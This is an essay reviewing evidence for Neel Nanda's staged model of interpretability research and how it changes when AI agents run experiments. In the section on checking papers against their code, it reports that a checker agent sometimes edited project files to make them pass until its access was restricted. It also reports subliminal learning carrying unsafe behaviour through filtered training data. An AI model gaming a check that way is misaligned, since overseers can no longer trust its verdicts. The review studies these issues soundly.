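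The interpretability version therefore adds little to the basic division of the work, but it lets researchers go back more freely. Peng thinks changing the problem during the last two phases is almost always a mistake, while Nanda considers returning to exploration normal. The difference makes sense if Peng's analyst has only one dataset. She can't fairly test a new question on the data that suggested it, and collecting more may take years. An interpretability researcher can often write new prompts and run the model on them the same afternoon. She can also change the model's activations to test a causal claim, which an analyst with a finished dataset can't do.

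Testing on new prompts can show whether a result was a fluke of the old ones. But a researcher who has studied only one chat model still has a sample of one model, so some reason for the statisticians' caution remains.

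## Is there evidence that working in stages helps human researchers?

Nanda's stage model involves three claims, each of which needs its own kind of evidence. Showing that projects pass through the stages would require following projects as they happen, including the ones that fail. Showing that researchers misjudge which stage they are in would require comparing what they believe they are doing with their notes. Showing that the advice improves results would require giving it to some researchers and not to others.

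No published study seems to have done any of this with interpretability researchers. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) comes closest. It reconstructs a three-step workflow for finding circuits from several earlier papers, in which researchers repeated the steps with a slightly different dataset or level of detail until the explanation satisfied them. This fits Nanda's description of moving back and forth, but the workflow comes from projects that succeeded, and researchers rarely publish what they did in the weeks before they had a question.

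Sharkey and colleagues complain that the field often treats hypotheses as conclusions, which suggests that researchers do misjudge how far they have got. But their complaint is about published papers, and it concerns a later point in a project than the confusion Nanda sees in beginners, who think they are testing hypotheses when they are still exploring.

Other sciences provide little evidence on this either. *Perspective from the Literature on the Role of Expert Judgment* (2018) quotes Leek and colleagues, who wrote that "we know very little about how people analyse and process information" and called for more observational studies and randomised trials.

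The remaining evidence is testimony from Nanda, his team and a few researchers who have written about their own projects. Several of them describe getting lost without a plan, which is decent evidence that the problem exists. It is weaker evidence that working in stages helps, because a supervisor never sees how the same project would have gone without his advice. Almost any project can also be described in stages afterwards. Google DeepMind described the Claude Sonnet 4.5 project in two different ways, and both sounded reasonable.

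### Nanda's training stream

The best available record of results comes from Nanda's stream in the MATS mentoring programme. His call for autumn 2025 applicants set out three steps. The "exploration phase" in the table is a training period, not the exploration stage of a project.

| Step | Number of people | Length | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Open to anyone | About 12 hours, 20 at most | Research on a problem of the applicant's choice, with a write-up |
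| Exploration phase | About 32 | Five weeks online | Three part-time weeks of preparation, then a full-time two-week sprint in pairs |
| Research phase | About 8 | 12 weeks in Berkeley | A paper, written in pairs, with 90 minutes of supervision a week for each pair |

Nanda chooses the final eight largely on the quality of their sprint projects. He reported mentoring 50 junior researchers in three years and supervising more than 30 papers through MATS. He also said that almost everyone in recent cohorts had published at least one conference paper as joint first author. Five of the eight people in the latest cohort started with very little interpretability experience.

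The stream has continued in the same form. Ha (2025), in *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*, announced another intake starting in February 2026, with about 32 people at first and then about 8. MATS later said Nanda had worked with about 60 people. Nobody seems to have published results for the autumn 2025 intake.

These figures are impressive, but they could be much the same if the stages contributed nothing. Suppose that 12 of the 32 people in a sprint (38%) could write a good conference paper under any competent supervisor. If the sprint identifies those people well, seven of the final eight (88%) might publish.

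Selection may not work very well. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the programme's records, concludes that applications explain at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings. But the analysis leaves Nanda's stream out of its stream-by-stream comparisons, and two weeks of research should reveal more about a person than a CV does.

The effect of mentoring is harder to separate from the effect of the stages. Nanda says his main role is to lend people his research taste, including by helping them choose a problem, leave a dead end and design a clean experiment. The stage model is supposed to help with the same decisions, so a pair may do well simply because Nanda helped them decide. MATS also employs research managers, who meet most participants every week and help them when they are stuck.

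Comparing cohorts from before and after April 2025, when Nanda published the model, wouldn't solve this. He had presumably been giving similar advice in person for years. AI tools also improved a lot, and he strongly encourages participants to use them, so later cohorts should have achieved more anyway. The two dozen people who leave after the sprint aren't a fair comparison group either, since they lost a competition to those who stayed. In one cohort, Nanda also helped eight to ten of those who left write papers.

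### The gorilla experiment

Researchers in other fields have tested some of the ideas behind the model, including the idea that people who start with a hypothesis overlook other things in their data. Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, gave students an invented dataset with the body mass index and daily step count of 1,786 people. When plotted against each other, the two variables formed a picture of a waving gorilla. One group of students was asked to test three hypotheses, such as whether men and women differed in their average number of steps, and to report anything else they could conclude. The other group was asked only what they concluded from the data.

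Five of the 19 students with hypotheses (26%) found the gorilla, compared with 9 of the 14 without (64%). Yanai and Lercher describe the second group as almost five times more likely to find it, but this is a ratio of odds. The second group's success rate was about two and a half times as high.

The result is fragile. The reported p-value of 0.034 is one-sided, and the two-sided value is 0.040. If one more student in the group without hypotheses had missed the gorilla, the one-sided value would have been 0.076. Wagenmakers and Gronau reanalysed the data in *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX*, a post on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, and found the results about six times as likely if hypotheses get in the way as if they make no difference. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should now be about 86% confident that hypotheses get in the way. They find the idea plausible but call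 the evidence modest.

The comparison also seems to leave out 11 students who gave up early or never started. Students with hypotheses were more likely to be among them, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

The experiment started an argument about whether anyone can look at data without a hypothesis. In *The data-hypothesis relationship*, Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021) argued that every observation depends on some expectation about what matters. They also thought that finding a gorilla was nothing like making a discovery, because everyone recognises a gorilla and it has nothing to do with health. Yanai and Lercher replied in *The data-hypothesis conversation* that the gorilla only showed whether a student had plotted the data. They used "hypothesis" to mean an idea that someone sets out to test, not everything the person already believes.

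Felin and colleagues were not persuaded. In *Data bias*, they discussed an electrical current in the heart that its discoverers called "funny" because it behaved oddly. They argued that the behaviour was odd only to people who already had a model of how the heart keeps its rhythm.

Nanda's Othello-GPT project fits both positions. The earlier results puzzled him only because he expected models to store information linearly, but he found the answer by making plots without a particular answer in mind.

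For an interpretability project, the experiment supports plotting the data and reading the model's outputs before testing anything. That may take an hour, and the experiment doesn't show that researchers need a separate stage that can take up half the project. The students were also testing someone else's hypotheses in a single exercise, whereas a researcher who overlooks something early in a sprint has the rest of it to notice.

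### Exploration and success over a career

Evidence from careers covers a much longer period. Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, studied 2,128 artists, 4,337 film directors and 20,040 scientists. They located each person's hot streak, a run of unusually successful work, which for scientists meant papers with many citations after ten years. They then measured how varied the person's work was before and during the streak, using

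H = −(Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) / ln n

where n is the number of works in the period and pᵢ is the share of them on topic i. H is 0 if all the works are on one topic and 1 if each is on a different topic. A scientist with five papers on four topics scores 0.83, and one with four papers on one topic and a fifth on another scores 0.31. The chemist John Fenn scored 0.55 before his hot streak and 0.25 during it, when he concentrated on the work that later won him a Nobel Prize.

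When people switched from varied work to focused work, a hot streak was more likely than usual to begin, by 20.5% for artists, 13.8% for directors and 19.2% for scientists. These are relative increases, so a 10% chance for a scientist would become about 12%. A hot streak was less likely than usual to begin when people did varied work without then focusing, or focused work without a varied period before it.

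Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the effect is modest, the evidence is correlational, and they could study only people with long careers. Success may also lead to focus, since a scientist who finds something exciting has good reason to keep working on it.

The larger problem for the stage model is that Liu and colleagues mean something different by exploring. They counted scientists as exploring when they published on several topics, usually over a couple of years. An entire interpretability project, with all four stages, would normally count as one paper on one topic. Their study is therefore more relevant to Nanda's advice to try several small projects before committing to a large one. It supports even that advice only loosely, because his mini-projects last days and mostly go unpublished.

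### Does preregistration reduce false findings?

In preregistration, researchers publish their hypotheses and plans before collecting or examining the data. This is a stricter version of writing down predictions before an experiment, which Nanda recommends. If preregistration prevents false findings, the informal version might help too.

The evidence from psychology is mixed. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 others on similar topics from the same year. They expected the preregistered studies to report fewer positive results, smaller effects and fewer statistical errors, but found no robust difference in any of these. The preregistered studies did have larger samples. In a later summary, *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, the team reported that papers often departed from their preregistered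 plans.

Three earlier studies found fewer positive results with preregistration. The largest difference, 44% compared with 96%, came from a study of registered reports, where reviewers assess the plan before the researchers collect any data. Van den Akker and colleagues excluded registered reports, so reviewing the plan may matter more than publishing it.

Economists have found something similar. Brodeur and Cook, in *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, examined 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading journals. Preregistration alone made no meaningful difference, but trials with a complete analysis plan showed significantly fewer signs of p-hacking (adjusting an analysis until it gives a significant result).

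None of these studies counted false findings directly. A lower share of positive results might mean that researchers made fewer false claims, or that they preregistered riskier ideas. Researchers also chose whether to preregister, and the careful ones may have done so more often.

In the study closest to machine learning, *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023), people who regularly build predictive models tried a preregistration protocol in 90-minute sessions and said what they thought of it. The study didn't measure their results. Participants received the training data in advance with the outcomes shuffled, so they could get to know it without seeing what predicted the outcome. This step might also be useful in interpretability.

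Interpretability researchers need formal preregistration less than psychologists do, because they can get new data easily. But they still have plenty of freedom in choices such as which layer to examine and how strongly to steer. Writing down the layer, the prompts and the result that would count as failure is more likely to help than writing "I am now testing hypotheses", which the results from economics suggest would do little good.

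### A test that MATS could run

Nanda's sprint would be a convenient place for a trial because about 16 pairs work for the same two weeks and someone has to judge their projects anyway. The organisers could randomly assign half the pairs to stage-based check-ins every two days. At each check-in, a pair would say whether they lacked a question, evidence or a clear statement of their result, and choose their next experiment accordingly. Once they had a hypothesis, they would also write down a rival explanation and a result that would favour the rival.

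The other pairs would have equally long check-ins with the same staff about their general progress. Otherwise, any benefit might come from the extra attention.

Someone would then remove any mention of stages from the write-ups, and judges would score them without knowing which group each pair had been in. Separate scores for rigour, originality and clarity might not add much, because *MATS fellow selection* found that mentors' ratings on different qualities mostly reflected one overall impression. It would help to record plainer facts too, such as whether the pair tested a rival explanation and whether their main result held when somebody else repeated it on new prompts.

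The main obstacle is the small number of pairs. With eight in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were at least about 1.5 standard deviations. That would mean the average pair with stage-based check-ins did better than about 93% of the other pairs. Detecting a more believable difference of half a standard deviation would take about 128 pairs, or eight intakes, which is four years at two intakes a year.

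A similar experiment on research ideas had the same problem. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out an idea from either a human expert or a language model. Each spent about 100 hours on the project, and 58 experts reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas came from. When all 181 reviews are treated as independent, the human ideas did significantly better on four of the five main measures. But reviews of the same project aren't independent, and with one average score per project, none of the differences was significant. Adding judges to the MATS trial would make each score more reliable, but it wouldn't be a substitute for adding pairs.

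Si and colleagues got a clearer result by comparing each project's scores with the scores its idea had received before anyone carried it out, which removed much of the variation between ideas. The MATS trial could similarly use scores on the application task as a baseline. If those scores explained a quarter of the variation in sprint results, the trial would need about 96 pairs instead of 128.

It would be more efficient still to have the same people work both ways. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a trial like this, in which researchers reproduced published results with or without an AI agent. The assignments were balanced across researchers and papers, and the researchers did their tasks in a random order. But a researcher can stop using an agent between tasks more easily than they can unlearn thinking in stages. Many MATS participants will also have read Nanda's posts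 before they arrive, so a negative result might mean either that the stages don't help or that both groups were already using them.

The claim about misjudged stages would be much easier to test, and one or two sprints might be enough. Each evening, participants would record which stage they thought they were in and whether they felt stuck. Someone who hadn't seen their answers would judge the stage from their research logs. If Nanda's diagnosis is right, people who feel stuck will often believe they are testing hypotheses when their logs contain none. If this mistake is no more common among them than among people who are making progress, the diagnosis is probably wrong.

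## What happens to the stages when AI agents run the experiments?

In his stage model, Nanda assumes that a person runs the experiments. By late 2026, AI agents (language models that plan, write code and run it over many steps) can do much of this work. An agent could test the end-of-turn hypothesis overnight on several hundred random pairs of prompts, at every layer and in several models. A sceptical reader would want all of these checks, and they no longer need to take much of the researcher's time.

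The stages still describe what a project lacks, because an agent can also lack a question or evidence. But agents speed up some stages more than others, and people who build research agents don't always keep all four stages.

### How Mechanist divides the work

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, describe a system that investigates AI models with little human help. A person states a topic and the criteria for success, and a central program then calls four agents in turn:

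- The hypothesis agent searches about 13,000 studies of AI mechanisms and a database of 43 million papers from many fields, then proposes a hypothesis.
- The experiment agent chooses the data, models and metrics, does a quick trial run, and carries out the experiment using a library of 32 interpretability methods.
- The verification agent checks that every reported number comes from a completed experiment. It also tests whether a supported conclusion survives a change of method, dataset or model.
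- The iteration agent decides whether a failure lies in the hypothesis or in the experiment, and sends the work back to the agent responsible.

The cycle ends when the results hold up or a fixed budget of revisions runs out.

The agents share files but not conversation history, so the verification agent doesn't see the discussion that led to the hypothesis. A person testing her own idea still remembers what drew her to it. The iteration agent also gets an independent review from a model made by another company.

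| Nanda's stage | Who does it in Mechanist |
|---|---|
| Ideation | A person sets the topic, and the hypothesis agent narrows it down |
| Exploration | Nobody in particular |
| Understanding | The experiment, verification and iteration agents |
| Distillation | The verification agent checks robustness, but none of the four has the job of choosing the main claims and writing them up |

Mechanist's hypothesis agent explores mostly by reading papers, whereas Nanda wants researchers to gain surface area from the model itself. Mechanist keeps a record of findings, unresolved questions and untried directions from one project to the next, which resembles Nanda's highlights document. But it requires a hypothesis before every experiment, so it has no obvious place for the kind of undirected plotting Nanda did with Othello-GPT.

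Reading is a good source of hypotheses that resemble published ones, but it is less likely to suggest an explanation nobody has thought of.

### What Mechanist found

Mechanist's most alarming result concerns subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. Mechanist trained a teacher model to give unsafe laboratory advice, had it answer safety questions, and kept only the answers that GPT-4o judged safe. It then trained a student model on those answers. The student gave unsafe responses to 48.6% of laboratory questions that included images, compared with 20.3% before training and 18.3% for a student that learned from an ordinary teacher.

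The filter may have let some subtly bad advice through. GPT-4o gave each answer a one-word verdict, and the comparison with an ordinary teacher doesn't rule this out, because an ordinary teacher gives less bad advice to begin with. In a companion experiment, an image model that preferred bananas drew pictures of fruit, and a filter removed every picture of a banana. A student trained on the rest drew a banana 25.6% of the time when asked for its favourite fruit, compared with 2.1% for the control. This result is harder to explain by filtering errors, because a filter is much less likely to miss a banana than a slightly wrong instruction about needles.

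The main text and the appendix also name different models as the unsafe teacher. This matters because in the standard experiment, the teacher and the student start out as the same model.

Another project examined how models handle other people's beliefs. If a prompt states that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, a model may wrongly answer "Los Angeles" when asked where the final is, or "New Jersey" when asked where James believes it is. In Pythia-1B, a small open model, Mechanist found one attention head that mattered for reporting James's belief and three that mattered for reporting the facts.

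| Pythia-1B | Accuracy on what James believes | Accuracy on the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief head switched off | Fell from 86% to 34% | 71% |
| Three fact heads switched off | Rose to 100% | Fell from 78% to 21% |

Switching off random heads changed little. Wang, Fang and colleagues call this a mechanism theory of belief, but the results also fit a simpler explanation, in which one head copies a city from the prompt and the others recall what the model learned in training. Without the recall heads, a model that always repeated the city in the prompt would always be right about what James believes and usually wrong about the world. A researcher could distinguish between the two explanations with prompts that mention Los Angeles but don't describe anyone's beliefs about it.

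Mechanist then used the heads to improve the model's answers. A probe detected which kind of question the prompt contained, and the system amplified the matching heads. The net gain was 15.3% in a model with 410 million parameters, 8.8% in one with a billion and 3.5% in one with 2.8 billion, so the method may help little in a large model. Putting a hint in the prompt did worse at all three sizes.

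In the last case, Mechanist steered Evo 2, a model that generates DNA, towards proteins with more alpha helices, a common spiral structure. Steering with a component from an existing sparse autoencoder raised the predicted helix content from 43.8% to 56.6% across 900 sequences. With a random component, the kind of control Nanda asks for, it was 43.2%.

A test on 16 recent interpretability papers gives a better indication of how often Mechanist fails than its four successes do. Mechanist received the papers' central claims, without the papers or their code, and had to design experiments to check them. Human experts scored its reliability at between 83% and 92% on data, design, execution and analysis, roughly 9 to 13 points above Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent. This is good evidence about the understanding stage, where the hypothesis already exists. The evidence on ideation is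 weaker, because a language model scored Mechanist's hypotheses before anyone had tested them.

### Searching for a concept that someone else chose

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agent configurations on a narrower job. In each of 20 tasks, the agent received a concept, such as Portuguese or job postings, and had to find the component that best represented it among the 131,072 in a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B. The agent could write texts and see which components they activated as often as it liked before submitting one answer.

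The overall score is the average of three measures. Rank compares how prominent the chosen component is with a reference component chosen by experts, where 100 means equally prominent. Selectivity is

100 × (2A − 1)

where A is the chance that a text expressing the concept activates the component more than a control text does. Steering is

100 × (T − T₀) / 4

where T rates how strongly the model's output expresses the concept when the component is amplified, on a scale from 0 to 4. T₀ is the rating without steering or with a random direction, whichever is higher. Negative scores count as zero.

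| | Overall | Rank | Selectivity | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reference | 85.6 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.8 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.4 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.0 | 73.5 | 92.0 | 29.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.9 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.3 | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (lowest) | 50.3 | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 |

The top three are effectively tied. Agents came close to the experts on selectivity, but the gap is larger than it looks. A component with a score of 92.9 puts about 3.5% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 0.5% for the expert reference.

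The best agent's steering score was little more than half the expert score. Tan, He and colleagues conclude that agents are weak at finding components with causal effects. However, the interface gave agents only activations and ranks, so they apparently couldn't try steering before they submitted. Some of the expert components also came from a public list of ones known to steer well. A person who could only observe activations might have done badly too. The result still confirms that a component can detect a concept well without controlling it.

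Agents that searched more did not clearly do better. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 115 texts per task and came seventh, while Kimi K3 wrote 39 and came first. Across all ten agents, the overall score has a rank correlation of about −0.2 with the number of texts and about 0.2 with the number of components tested. With so few agents, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

How the agents interpreted their results seems to have mattered more. When Claude Opus 5 was looking for the concept of a cat, it found a component that responded strongly to sentences about cats. It then tried "Copycat killer", which activated the component even more, and correctly rejected the component because it was detecting the letters c-a-t. When looking for a Portuguese component, the same model ran the right control by testing an English translation of its Portuguese text, but it submitted the component even though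 the activation was higher on the English (4.5) than on the Portuguese (3.8).

These agents knew from the start what they were looking for, so their search belongs mostly to the understanding stage, and the results don't show that exploration matters less than Nanda thinks. The comparison is also between different models, so it doesn't show what would happen if one of them searched for twice as long.

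### When the right answer proves little

One way to test a research agent is to check whether it reaches the same conclusion as a published paper. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it the parts of six known circuits to explain. It proposed hypotheses, designed prompts to test them, and revised its explanation, using about 14 tool calls for each part. Its explanations agreed with the published ones fairly often.

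A much simpler system did about as well as the agent. It used the same model, which received a fixed set of results and produced an explanation in one pass, without being able to run further experiments. Either the agent's extra experiments added little, or the comparison couldn't detect what they added.

The model had also memorised some of the answers. When the researchers asked about the circuit that picks out the indirect object in GPT-2 Small, it listed the heads and their roles from memory, though its output during the experiments never mentioned recognising the task. For another circuit, it could guess something close to the published mechanism from the task alone.

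One test of how much the evidence mattered replaced the real results with increasingly scrambled ones. Accuracy hardly fell until the results were more than 70% noise, then dropped sharply. The agent therefore didn't rely on memory alone, but its resistance to moderate noise could come either from memory or from a pattern still visible in the results.

The published answers are also sometimes wrong, so an agent can lose marks for an accurate report. An earlier paper labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous token" head, but on 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most strongly to the previous token only 42% of the time.

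Haklay and colleagues propose a way to test groupings of attention heads without a published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. They swap the weights that determine where a head attends, then separately those that determine what it passes on, and average the two changes to get a distance between the heads. Good groups contain heads that are close to each other and far from the rest. The experts' groups scored better than random ones on all five circuits tested, and the agent's groups usually scored between the two. But the test checks only which heads belong together, so a correct group could still have a wrong description.

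### Checking papers against their code

Agents can also check research, including research by other agents. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker that reads a project's report, reruns its code, and tries its findings on new data or models. The paper applies it to 30 interpretability projects: ten replications of published work by agents, ten projects on open questions by agents, and ten projects written by people. The research agents and the checker both used Scribe, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that records an agent's code and results in a notebook.

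More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility problem. Many of these problems were mundane, such as missing packages, but some affected the conclusions. One research agent reported that its results "strongly supported" a circuit that retained −4.2% of the model's performance. Another calculated its main measure on the first 20 examples without saying so.

| Problems found by | Number |
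|---|---|
| Both the checker and the human judge | 67 |
| The checker only | 51 |
| The human judge only | 20 |

The checker agreed with the human judges on over 80% of items. If all 51 reported problems are real, the checker found 86% of them and the humans found 63%. The true gap is probably smaller, because the checker ran three times and a failure in any run counted against a project, while the human judges checked each project once. Some of the reported problems are also questions of taste, such as whether repeated code is redundant. The judges were three of the paper's own authors, one for each project.

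The checker's agreement with the humans fell to about 45% when it could only read the report, or could read the code but not run it. This supports Nanda's advice to rerun critical experiments, and to rewrite any that an AI coded, because a convincing report is weak evidence that the experiments or their code are sound.

Someone still has to check the checker's work, and people noticed things it missed. In a project on multilingual instructions, a human judge saw that a figure presented as an average came from a single translation task. In early trials, the checker also sometimes edited a project's files to make the project pass. Bai and colleagues forbade this and restricted the checker's access.

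### Can agents choose what to investigate?

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested the choice of experiments separately from the coding. The model under test described each experiment and read the results, while another model always wrote and ran the code. The eight tasks came from general AI research, such as selecting training data, and each allowed 40 hours on one graphics processor. They measured taste as

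compute the expert needed / compute the model needed

to reach the same score. This is close to Nanda's information per unit time, with a score standing in for information.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half as much computing time as the best human expert on each task. The best models' score has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so any weakness found in 2026 may not last.

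However, interpretability researchers often have no score to aim for. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop, and the human experts could see their scores. Models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. In the strongest human runs, the experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

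None of the 540 model submissions classified contained a truly new element, and neither did the human experts' submissions. The tasks may not have required one.

TasteVal doesn't test the choice of a problem. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) came closer by asking six models to propose small follow-up experiments to recent papers on language processing. Of the 415 they proposed, 194 were judged sound, valuable and new, but only about 5% of those carried out opened a new direction. When the agents picked a favourite from a set of five, it was the most valuable 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. Taking the experiment they wrote first did about as well as taking their favourite. Other language models made all these judgements, and nobody gave human researchers the same task.

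*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared models with people on 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers about which proposal was better 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time. Newer models may have narrowed this gap.

### Which stage now limits progress?

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who estimated that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week. They put most of that time into more research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a substantial need to verify AI output, which suggests that the bottleneck is moving to later stages.

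The survey covered many sciences, and Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI helps less in the laboratory. A chemist's hypotheses may wait months because someone has to mix the chemicals. In interpretability, an agent can test a hypothesis the same night, so a researcher's backlog should consist mainly of unchecked results.

The human judges in the study by Bai and colleagues needed 2.2 hours per project. At that rate, one person can check three or four projects a day. If her agents finish ten every night, six or seven go unchecked each day.

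When hypotheses are easy to generate, checking them becomes more valuable as well as more time-consuming. Suppose agents test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 50 are true, with a test that detects 90% of true ones and wrongly passes 5% of false ones. About 45 true and 48 false hypotheses will pass, so a positive result is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. Repeating the test independently on those that passed leaves about 41 true and two false. That takes 93 more tests, whereas testing 1,000 new hypotheses would again give positive results that are wrong about half the time.

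Checking therefore looks like the main limit for now, which makes understanding and distillation the limiting stages. Choosing the question may be the harder limit in the long run, since checkers can already find many errors by running code, but nobody has an equally good test for whether a question was worth asking. There is less evidence that agents choose questions badly, though, and much of it relies on models' judgments.

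### How researchers might divide their time

A computational biologist quoted in Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* expects scientists to start the day by reviewing what their agents ran overnight and adjusting the direction of the work. Scientists already seem to keep control of the research question. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied over half a million scientific messages to ChatGPT and found that scientists often ask it for directions to explore, but usually supply the idea themselves once they are developing a specific question. Wang, Fang and colleagues likewise recommend that people set Mechanist's goals and criteria, although it can run without them. Bai and colleagues would leave novelty, contribution and framing to human reviewers and give agents the checks that require running code.

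Nanda's rules for exploration need some adjustment when agents run the experiments. A researcher may need only two minutes to read the result of an experiment that took an agent three hours, so she should try to maximise what she learns per hour of her own attention. Nanda's time limits also become ambiguous, because an agent might run hundreds of experiments in the two hours after which a beginner should change approach. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) describes this as a stopping problem. One way to deal with it is to fix the number of runs in advance, as Mechanist does with its revisions.

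A researcher should probably still read some of the raw outputs herself. An agent's summary will leave out whatever the agent considered unimportant, and even Nanda overlooked the first clue in his Othello-GPT plots. Reading 30 raw outputs takes a few minutes and can reveal something that no one asked the agent to look for.

Researchers can also give the stage model to the agents. A commenter on Nanda's post described putting its advice into an agent's instructions, but didn't report a comparison that would isolate its effect. Such a comparison would be much easier to run than a MATS trial with 128 pairs of people. A run of Claude Opus 5.5 on TasteVal cost $282 on average, so 128 runs, half with the stage advice, would cost about $36,000 and might take a week or two. The tasks would have to start from a vague question instead of a score, or the agents would have nothing to explore. A positive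 result would help anyone building research agents, but it wouldn't show that the advice helps people.
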